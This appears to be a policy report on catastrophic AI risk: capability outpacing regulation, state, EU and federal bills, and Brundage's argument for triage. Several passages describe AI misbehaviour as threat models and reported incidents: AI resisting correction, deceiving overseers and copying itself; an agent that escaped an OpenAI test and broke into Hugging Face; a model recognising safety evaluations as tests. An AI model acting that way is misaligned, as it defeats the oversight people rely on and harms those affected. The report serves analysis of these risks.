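# Policy for AI catastrophic risks when governance can only partly avert the worst outcomes

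## How far AI governance lags behind AI capability

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. AI governance consists of the laws, regulators, standards, audits, company policies and international agreements that constrain how companies build AI and how people use it. Much of frontier AI governance concerns catastrophic risk, the chance that a model will cause very large-scale harm or help someone else cause it.

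Definitions of "very large" vary widely. California's law on frontier models sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The people most worried about AI fear billions of deaths, a takeover by AI systems, or a stable worldwide dictatorship. Some of them argue that governance has fallen too far behind to rule out such outcomes and can only make them less likely, so effort should go first to the dangers where it helps most. Their argument rests on the factual premise that AI capability is advancing faster than the rules and will probably continue to do so.

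### Three worst cases

An attacker who wants a biological weapon has to choose or design a pathogen, obtain it, grow it, keep it alive and spread it. Each step takes laboratory skill that is hard to learn from written instructions. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, premises and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 killed nobody. An AI model that can find the fault in a failed experiment, or suggest changes that make a virus more contagious, could supply part of the missing skill. The attackers' resources limit the harm that most weapons do, but a contagious pathogen multiplies on its own, so a small group could in principle start a pandemic worse than any in history.

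Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways that people can no longer correct. Developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, and the resulting model may behave differently from what they wanted in situations that no test covered. A capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction, because correction would stop it from reaching its goal. It might deceive the people checking it, copy itself to other computers or acquire money. The danger grows when companies use models to build the next models, since the new models can inherit faults from the old ones. In the extreme case, AI systems end up with the power that people and governments hold now, and humanity may not survive.

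AI systems that do what their owners want are enough to make lasting totalitarianism possible. Dictatorships so far have depended on the cooperation of many people. In 1989, East Germany's Stasi had about 90,000 staff and about twice as many informers for a population of 16 million, but the regime still fell once its forces held back from shooting at crowds. AI could read every message, identify dissidents and operate weapons, so a ruler would need far fewer people to cooperate. Past regimes also ended through military defeat, a leader's death, revolt or defection. A worldwide regime would have no foreign enemy to defeat it, and revolt and defection might no longer bring it down if machines did its policing.

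### How fast capability is moving

The most direct recent measurement comes from the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studied how much Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was speeding up its research by using AI. METR's researchers worked with internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and internal staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews.

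METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. In passages quoted by the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR says the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

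METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the processing power used to train models) did not explain the change. It roughly estimated that 80% of it came from AI doing research work. The headline figure for the acceleration may be a little too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and growth in the baseline period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls. Infobae reported that some thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

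Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. His reason is fair, but the redactions leave legislators who are deciding whether to limit the pace of AI research without the best evidence about that pace. Zvi supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the redacted evidence.

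Anyone who judges progress by released models faces the same problem. Zvi notes that an observer who saw only those models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump in April with Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic had earlier estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times, and the figure rose to 1.9 once METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The increase therefore reflects fuller data at least as much as further acceleration.

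In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had escaped an internal test, reached the open internet and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. The test had prompted the models to attempt advanced hacking, but the escape was accidental.

Fast progress in AI does not by itself mean that current models are dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. The concern is how capable models will be by the time binding rules are in place.

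### The laws that exist

As of 4 December 2026 the United States has no federal law on frontier AI safety. The only AI measure that the current Congress had passed by August, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*, makes it a crime to share AI-generated deepfakes and "revenge porn". Binding rules come from a few states and from the European Union. The three best-known sets of rules, as enacted, are these:

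| Law | Main targets | Start date | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same companies as SB 53 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
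| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | All general-purpose models; extra duties above 10^25 operations | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. A large developer must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. It must also send the state summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses only internally, and it may not retaliate against employees who report safety concerns. The developer writes the plan and decides how much risk is acceptable. The law does not require an independent audit, and it gives the state no power to stop a release.

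New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which banned deploying models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing the act in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's frontier safety law, with a shorter reporting deadline and a new oversight office. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a frontier safety law.

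The European rules go further and require every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the largest models must also run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information and, as a last resort, order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Models do not need its approval before release, and those already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

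CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, despite a political climate less favorable to regulation, that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. But this consensus leaves large gaps. None of the three laws limits how fast a company may automate its own research, the process METR measured. All three also largely omit authoritarian misuse. A government is the most likely actor to establish AI-enabled totalitarianism, yet SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU Act does not apply to military or national-security uses.

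At the federal level, voluntary arrangements fill some of the gap in governance. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary vetting of advanced models. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with him that relies largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits, as reported in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). A White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

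### What three federal bills would add

Three bills that would go well beyond this are still before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter *Transformer*, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest and least prescriptive of the bills. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. Developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organizations that the government licenses. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary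 could suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill would not set a binding federal safety standard.

The original bill would also have barred states from adding their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) objected to similar wording in the June draft from which the bill grew, calling that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but worse than nothing because of its effect on state laws. Trahan's revision of 19 November would instead override only weaker state rules. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not signed on to the revision. A week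 after Trahan published a summary of the changes, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted that the bill text was still unpublished.

Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The licensing bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Independent organizations would do the testing, as in the FRONTIER Act.

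The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strongest proposal. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. In practice, CAISI could forbid fully automated AI development. One of the draft's three sponsors, Celeste Maloy of Utah, is a Republican. In the sponsors' joint release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes the proposal as a floor on which states can build.

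The bill's main weakness is that, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, most of the other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill on the first day of its new session in January 2027, they would bind from July 2028. At METR's central estimate, 18 months now bring as much AI progress as three years did before October 2025, with a range from about two years to four and a half.

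### Why the gap arises

Congressional procedure explains part of the lag. Obernolte and Trahan published their first draft, the 269-page Great American AI Act, on 4 June, and as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. They split it up, and the safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* rightly called this fast by congressional standards. Progress then slowed as the Senate Commerce Committee postponed its work on AI bills because its members could not agree, and the House left for the midterm election campaign. By mid-September, none of the pieces had reached the House floor. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte told an industry conference, as Saxena reported. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Jurisdiction will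 still matter then, because some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own territory.

Faster legislation would not solve the whole problem, because legislators also have to know what to regulate. David Collingridge described this difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can easily change its course but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries, investments and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. AI illustrates both halves of the dilemma. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 with particular uses of AI in mind, and legislators had to rework it hurriedly when general-purpose chatbots arrived. Five years after the proposal, President Trump regards the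 AI industry as an engine of the American stock market, so any rule that might slow the industry would work against his interests.

Even when legislators respond quickly to an AI incident, their bill may not cover the event that prompted it. Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. But it covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents that happen outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill as worded would probably not have covered it.

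Legislators can soften the dilemma by writing laws that leave the details for later. The SAFE AI Act, for example, would let an agency set and revise the standards. In a comment published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, favors a competitive market of independent verifiers over fixed rules. Both approaches shift the burden from the legislature to the testers, and qualified testers are scarce. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposed testing requirement would be only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows, so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute adds that the proposal assumes a private assessment industry that does not yet exist. It suggests that government testers might be quicker and more independent, since there are only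 about five frontier companies to examine. The work is also getting harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favors compulsory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and their behavior is harder to explain.

Lobbying has clearly influenced policy on chips. After months of pressure from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report, though none had shipped by then. The record on safety rules is more mixed. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, says that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and third-party audits. In September the heads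 of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed a slower pace. How much compulsory oversight they would accept is still untested.

The firmest resistance in 2026 came from the White House. In February it wrote to the leader of the state Senate in Utah that it was "categorically opposed" to a Utah Republican's frontier AI bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In September Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

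Competition between states is behind much of this. Trump considers the industry critical to America's position in the world, and some advocates of slower development also worry about rival states. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legal limits on recursive self-improvement but rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A government that reasons this way will hesitate to impose any rule that its rivals do not face.

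The politics may now be shifting. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and in one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. But their majorities, at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, are short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills but describes their scope and timing as uncertain under divided government. For the next year or more, the binding rules for American developers are likely to be a few states' transparency laws and, for models they offer in Europe, the EU Act.

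## The argument for triage in AI policy

The policy researcher Miles Brundage published *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* on 22 February 2026, according to Buteau's *Lessons from Miles Brundage*. Triage, a term from battlefield medicine, means deciding which risks to address first when there isn't enough attention for all of them, and accepting that some will get little or none. Brundage worked at OpenAI until 2024 and now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that favors compulsory audits and would gain influence from them. He openly promotes AVERI in the essay.

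In late 2024 he had written that the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025. It did not get any, and the essay sets a lower goal. As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. AI capability is advancing faster than governance.
2. Governments and companies lost much of 2025, when they could have started on strong rules and defenses.
3. The time, political attention and skilled people now available cannot cover every AI risk.
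4. The worst outcomes could happen, but a fairly modest effort, made soon, could avoid them.
5. Policy should therefore secure the bare minimum against the worst outcomes first, even though other serious harms will get less attention.

### What the 80/20 claim means

Brundage names his goal after the rule of thumb that 20% of the work often yields 80% of the result. He thinks policy can at best mitigate 80% of the risks with 20% of the effort people would have made if AI progress had been slower and governance had started earlier. There is no longer time for that full effort, but 20% of it could still be much more than anyone is doing today. Brundage adds that even this goal may be impossible.

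The figures are more a slogan than an estimate. Brundage offers no calculation, and "80% of the risks" could mean 80% of the separate dangers or 80% of the total expected harm. But the claim does assume steeply diminishing returns. Suppose the thorough effort would take 100 units of work and remove all the risk. If the first 20 units remove 80% of it, they remove four percentage points each, and the other 80 remove a quarter of a point each. The early work is then 16 times as productive as the rest, or more if the thorough effort would leave some risk in place.

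In parts of AI policy, partial measures could plausibly avert much of the harm. Rules for the five or so frontier companies would cover most of the present danger. Partial protection against model theft is less promising, because a company that closes most of the ways into its servers can still have the model stolen through one it missed.

### Whether change will be so fast

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the urgency. They accept that AI may matter as much as electricity did, but they expect its effects to take decades. Researchers first have to invent a method, then companies have to build products with it, and then people and organizations have to change how they work, and each stage can move only so fast. Because AI's benefits and risks come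 mostly from its use, faster invention does not by itself bring faster upheaval.

Their main precedent is electrification. Factories gained little from electric power for almost 40 years after Edison's first generating station, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. Safety slows adoption further. The software company Epic's sepsis prediction tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but at most 3.5% of working hours involved it. Both figures are now more than two years old.

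Invention has sped up since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. Two signs are METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of improvement has doubled and the announcement on 20 November 2026, by an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude, of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* cautions that such ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their view through 2026. An August essay of theirs, listed in *At a glance*, holds that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. If METR is right, AI can speed up that research a great deal without being able to do all of it.

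The better reply is that some of the worst risks do not depend on wide adoption. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026) concedes part of this, acknowledging that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI. On misuse, it relies instead on defenders gaining as much from AI as attackers do, and on resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

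Loss of control may also occur before a system is adopted, because AI companies use their own models before anyone else does. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July escaped from a test inside OpenAI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at lesser tasks. This approach protects people less if a model behaves well because it has noticed that it is being tested. Amodei reports in *The Adolescence of Technology* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized some of its pre-release safety evaluations as tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to improve methods for detecting it as well.

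*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, adds that effects that start gradually may not stay gradual. If they do, governments would have years to respond to mass unemployment, badly planned schooling and dependence on chatbots, which all spread through adoption. They might have no such time after the release of an engineered virus. Slow adoption would then be a reason to deal with the virus first, as Brundage recommends. Narayanan and Kapoor also call the slow pace of regulation a problem in itself, so they disagree with Brundage less about how slow regulation is than about what the delay endangers.

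### What 2025 cost

Brundage names four areas in which he thinks governments and companies missed their chance in 2025. Some have improved a little since.

| Area | What did not happen in 2025, according to Brundage | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | A legal duty to have a good safety policy, with outsiders checking that the company follows it | Congress has passed no frontier safety law; New York's act starts on 1 January |
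| Defense against misuse | Cheaper far-UVC lamps, which disinfect air; advance orders for vaccines; systematic patching of open-source software | AI companies run some cyberdefense programs |
| Safety research | Funding on a large scale, and access to what companies know about their models | Outside evaluators work inside Anthropic |
| Auditing | Laws creating enough demand for the profession to grow | A White House body wants developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December |

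He criticizes the laws that did pass. He thinks industry lobbying weakened SB 53 and the RAISE Act, American pressure could undermine enforcement of the EU's AI Act, and many other state laws deal with less urgent risks. He argues that a bad safety policy can meet California's requirement, and that the extra detail New York will require could just mean "detailed garbage". He also complains about the cuts to public health programs in 2025 and the new political funds set up that year to stop AI regulation.

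In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026), Kevin Frazier says he thinks legislators have been moving too fast. He cites proposals in Utah and Washington to make companion chatbots remind people that they are talking to AI, in some cases every hour. Nobody knows whether the reminders work, and users may learn to ignore notices that matter. Frazier wants such laws to require data collection on their effects and to expire unless legislators renew them. If he is right, delay in 2025 prevented some bad laws as well as some good ones. His example concerns consumer apps, though, and he accepts intervention against frontier AI risks once they are proven, while Brundage would intervene before then.

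The argument for triage would hold even if legislators had used 2025 well and still fallen behind, because they would face the same choice. In February, Brundage hoped for a federal compromise before the November elections. Congress did not pass one, so by his own measure the situation has since worsened.

### How scarce the resources are

Rationing makes sense only if the supply cannot grow quickly. Brundage's clearest example is auditors, since there are not enough qualified people to examine hundreds of companies for every kind of risk. Congress's time is also limited, as the slow progress of the FRONTIER Act showed.

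Narayanan and Kapoor explain why defenses are hard to build quickly. Congress must fund them, agencies must cooperate, and hospitals, power companies and local governments must act on what they learn. Many people in the American system can block this work. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the president, acting alone, can restrict a handful of AI companies, which makes restriction tempting to a government that is short of time. They consider it the weaker protection because openly downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government practicing triage could easily make the mistake of choosing the fastest measure over a more lasting one.

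Companies can move other resources quickly if they want to. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). It wants to use the delay of at least six weeks to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how closely its behavior matches what its developers intend. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety work, and more than 100 others are due to follow. Part of the shortage that Brundage describes therefore results from companies' choices about where to assign staff. Laws or public pressure could change those choices, so a policymaker who treats today's supply as fixed will give up on too much.

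### Whether a modest effort could avoid the worst

Brundage gives several reasons why an effort that falls well short of thorough might still be enough. Most people do not want to kill everyone, so imperfect safeguards can still work. AI companies have a selfish reason to avoid losing control of their systems. He believes making AI safe is easier than some people claim. AI can speed up safety research and the building of defenses. Many people will also do good with AI voluntarily, and those benefits could offset a great deal of harm.

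Some of these reasons are stronger than others. The rarity of murderous people helps against terrorism, but not against a model with the wrong goals or a ruler who wants obedience. Even for terrorism, Amodei points out that if the means become common, one person with the motive is enough. Brundage himself doubts how much self-interest protects against disasters. He notes that AI companies admit to cutting corners to keep up with rivals, and he cites the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people although the company had every reason to prevent it. The benefits of AI can make up for lost jobs or bad schooling, but they cannot compensate people who die in a pandemic.

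Narayanan and Kapoor challenge the premise by calling catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system works against its developers' intent on a disastrous scale, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the matter. But astronomers had time to keep measuring because they knew the date of the possible impact, whereas the decisive evidence that an AI system is dangerous might be the disaster itself.

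Others believe that partial measures cannot prevent an AI takeover at all. If they are right, triage cannot help against loss of control. Brundage's argument requires that the danger be real and that partial measures can reduce it. Amodei takes much the same position. He rejects both the claim that a trained model could never turn on people and the claim that a powerful one inevitably will, and he thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. Neither man can show that this position is correct. It is an informed judgment about how hard the problem is, and the argument for triage depends on it more than on any figure about the pace of AI.

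### Where the worst outcomes end

Brundage's worst cases are an AI-enabled biological weapon that kills billions, a takeover by AI systems, and stable totalitarianism across the world. Below them he puts outcomes that are "very bad" but that policy will probably not avoid entirely:

- an unjust economic transition that causes much suffering and many suicides
- widespread addiction to AI, and "AI psychosis", meaning delusions linked to the use of chatbots
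- a rushed and badly planned transformation of education
- AI-enabled terrorist attacks that kill thousands or millions
- stable AI-enabled totalitarianism in at least a few countries for a few decades.

Two items on this list seem too severe to count as lesser harms. An attack that killed a million people would be one of the deadliest acts in history. An attack that killed a billion would kill a thousand times as many, so if priority depends on expected deaths, the two deserve equal weight when the smaller attack is a thousand times as likely. Smaller attacks are usually more likely than larger ones, so severity alone cannot determine which should come first.

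Brundage's ranking makes little difference for contagious pathogens, because safeguards against a billion deaths are mostly the same as safeguards against a million. Someone who releases a virus cannot set the death toll, which depends on how the virus spreads and how well governments respond. The ranking matters more for weapons that do not spread by themselves, such as nerve gas or anthrax. Those cannot plausibly kill billions, so a government that followed the ranking strictly would put little into stopping them.

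Totalitarianism in a few countries is a harder case for Brundage. Amodei suggests that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome in China, which has about 1.4 billion people, so a few totalitarian countries could hold a fifth of humanity or more. The harm would last for decades, and might last longer than Brundage allows, because automated policing would protect a national regime from its subjects as well as it would protect a global one. Amodei also warns that a state with a big enough lead in AI could dominate the others, so preventing a global dictatorship may well mean stopping a national one early.

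Brundage does not say what separates his two lists, but the test that fits them best is whether the world could recover. After a million deaths, the survivors could rebuild and learn to defend themselves. While some countries remain free, they can shelter exiles, put pressure on a dictatorship and perhaps outlast it. By that test, he puts both hard cases on the right list, provided that they stay contained, which nobody could know when they began. The test also applies only to humanity as a whole, since the people killed, or a generation that lived and died under such a regime, would never recover.

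### Harms that are already here

Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a normal technology, its systemic harms become far more important than the catastrophic ones. These systemic harms include entrenched discrimination, heavy job losses in some occupations, growing inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. According to a review of their work in the legal journal Jotwell, their case does not extend to laws against harms that generative AI already causes, such as misinformation and deepfakes. On this view, Brundage asks people AI has already harmed to wait while officials prepare for disasters that may never happen.

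AI catastrophes may not be far off. Amodei wrote in January that AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields could be one to two years away. Congress has acted against sexual deepfakes but not against catastrophic risk, so it has not been neglecting present harms for the sake of future ones. Some measures address both kinds of harm. A law that makes companies disclose how they test their models and protects employees who report problems will help expose discrimination as well as danger.

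The objection is stronger where the two aims conflict. Licensing only a few developers might keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it would also concentrate the market and make inequality and abuse of power harder to resist. Anyone who puts preventing catastrophes first has to accept some of that harm.

### Dire warnings and modest proposals

Amodei's essay of about 20,000 words came out on 26 January 2026, four weeks before Brundage's, and raised a related dispute. He described AI that might rebel, help terrorists or entrench dictators. He recommended that governments intervene "as surgically as possible", starting with transparency laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and pass stricter rules if those laws revealed stronger evidence of danger. He argued that badly aimed rules often backfire, that they burden people who doubt the risks and may be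 right, and that extreme demands cause a backlash.

In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Jeremy Kahn (2026) thought these remedies were the best reason to read the essay. Frazier also praised its restraint. Shakeel Hashim took the opposite view in Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*. California did not pass SB 53, a light transparency law, until September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Hashim asked how legislators would then write binding rules within the year or two that Amodei thought might remain. He also complained that Amodei never made clear whether he put transparency first because it was wise or because it was all that politicians would accept. He said such timid proposals would make it easy to dismiss Amodei's warnings as hype.

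Within five months Amodei had moved much of the way towards his critic's position. In a June essay, described in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026), he wrote that it was time to go beyond transparency to binding regulation. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that failed safety tests, as it can ground aircraft. He also conceded Hashim's point about time, writing that AI could become enormously powerful in the years Congress can take to act. Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO Amodei seeks tougher AI rules* lists four subjects for the tests: cyberattacks, biological threats, loss of control, and AI's ability to speed up research that would make the other dangers worse.

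On 30 November he went further and proposed rules for what companies do before releasing a model. InfoCom reports that a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help improve later ones, and that the government could stop training if capability passed set limits without matching safeguards. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days.

Amodei's sequence worked in a sense, since more evidence of risk, especially in cybersecurity, led him to ask for stronger rules. But Congress has passed none of his proposals, as Hashim predicted.

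Brundage's aims are modest in a different way from Amodei's, though the same charge seems to apply to him, since he fears billions of deaths and sets out to mitigate 80% of the risk. In January, Amodei proposed light rules for a wide range of dangers, whereas Brundage wants demanding rules and close outside checks, and saves effort by applying them to fewer companies and fewer risks. If the worst outcomes are as near as both men think, Brundage's approach suits the danger better.

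### Whether lower aims fulfill themselves

People who expect a policy to fail may stop working for it and so cause it to fail. Brundage makes this charge against influential people in AI companies and government who say that Congress is broken, that nothing happens in an election year, or that politics is too polarized. He agrees that Congress is broken but objects to using that as a reason to put the problem off for another year.

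Congress passed no frontier safety law before the November elections, as the pessimists had expected. This does not settle who was right, because their pessimism may have contributed to the outcome. Even on 9 September, eight weeks before the vote, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety requirements and for "meaningful action over policy perfection" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders also want a bill.

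The same charge can be made against Brundage. A legislator who hears that full protection is unachievable may feel free to offer little, and a company resisting a stricter rule can quote Brundage. In his defense, he pairs his pessimism with a demand for immediate action, whereas the people he criticizes use theirs to justify waiting. He also says he hopes for more than the minimum but concentrates on it because even the minimum is in doubt.

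This defense is stronger on his motives than on the effect on negotiations. In New York, Governor Hochul bargained away the RAISE Act's ban on unreasonably risky models. If the legislature had started with the transparency rules that survived, she might have bargained some of those away too. Advocates can use triage to decide which demands to give up last, but if they start by asking only for the minimum, they will probably get less.

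## Measuring partial prevention and ranking the risks

A government that wants to prioritize the worst AI risks has to know how much each measure would reduce them. Partial prevention lowers the probability, size, spread or duration of a catastrophe, or delays it, without ruling it out. A policy can have one of these effects without the others, so a claim that it "reduces the risk" is incomplete until someone specifies which effect it has.

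### Five ways to avert part of a catastrophe

| Form | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lower probability | The chance that the catastrophe happens in a given period | A developer trains its model to refuse help with making pathogens |
| Smaller size | The harm done where it strikes | Hospitals stock antiviral drugs, so fewer infected people die |
| Less spread | The number of people, systems or countries it reaches | Network operators cut off infected computers |
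| Shorter duration | The time until the harm ends | A constitution makes emergency powers lapse unless parliament renews them |
| Delay | The date at which the danger begins | A developer postpones a training run |

The usual summary of a single danger is its expected harm, the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. An attack with a 10% chance of killing a million people has an expected toll of 100,000. Halving either the chance or the size of the attack saves 50,000 lives in expectation. Halving both saves 75,000, because the second measure halves an expected toll that the first has already halved. *Strategic Risk Reduction* (2026) adds that work to prevent an attack and work to limit its damage can also make each other easier or harder. If the same few security specialists guard a model against theft and plan the response to a theft, more work on one job leaves them less time for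 the other. Good records of who used the model would make both jobs easier.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide extinction into three steps. A catastrophe has to start (probability c), then become global (g), then kill everyone (e), so the probability of extinction is p = c × g × e. If c is 10%, g is 50% and e is 20%, then p is 1%. Halving any of the three halves p, so cutting c from 10% to 5% halves p, while cutting g from 50% to 45% reduces it by only a tenth. They advise planners to ask how many times they could halve each probability, and not to work on any that will stay near 100%. A large asteroid that hit the Earth would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids, which lowers c, and to securing food for the survivors, which lowers e.

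The available forms of prevention depend on the danger. A virus spreads through many rounds of infection, and each round is another chance to stop it. If cases double every week, a government that acts a week sooner has half as many to contain. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also consider an AI system that kills people to keep them from interfering with its goals. Such a system might gain its power in one jump, leaving few chances to respond, and unlike a virus, it would look for survivors.

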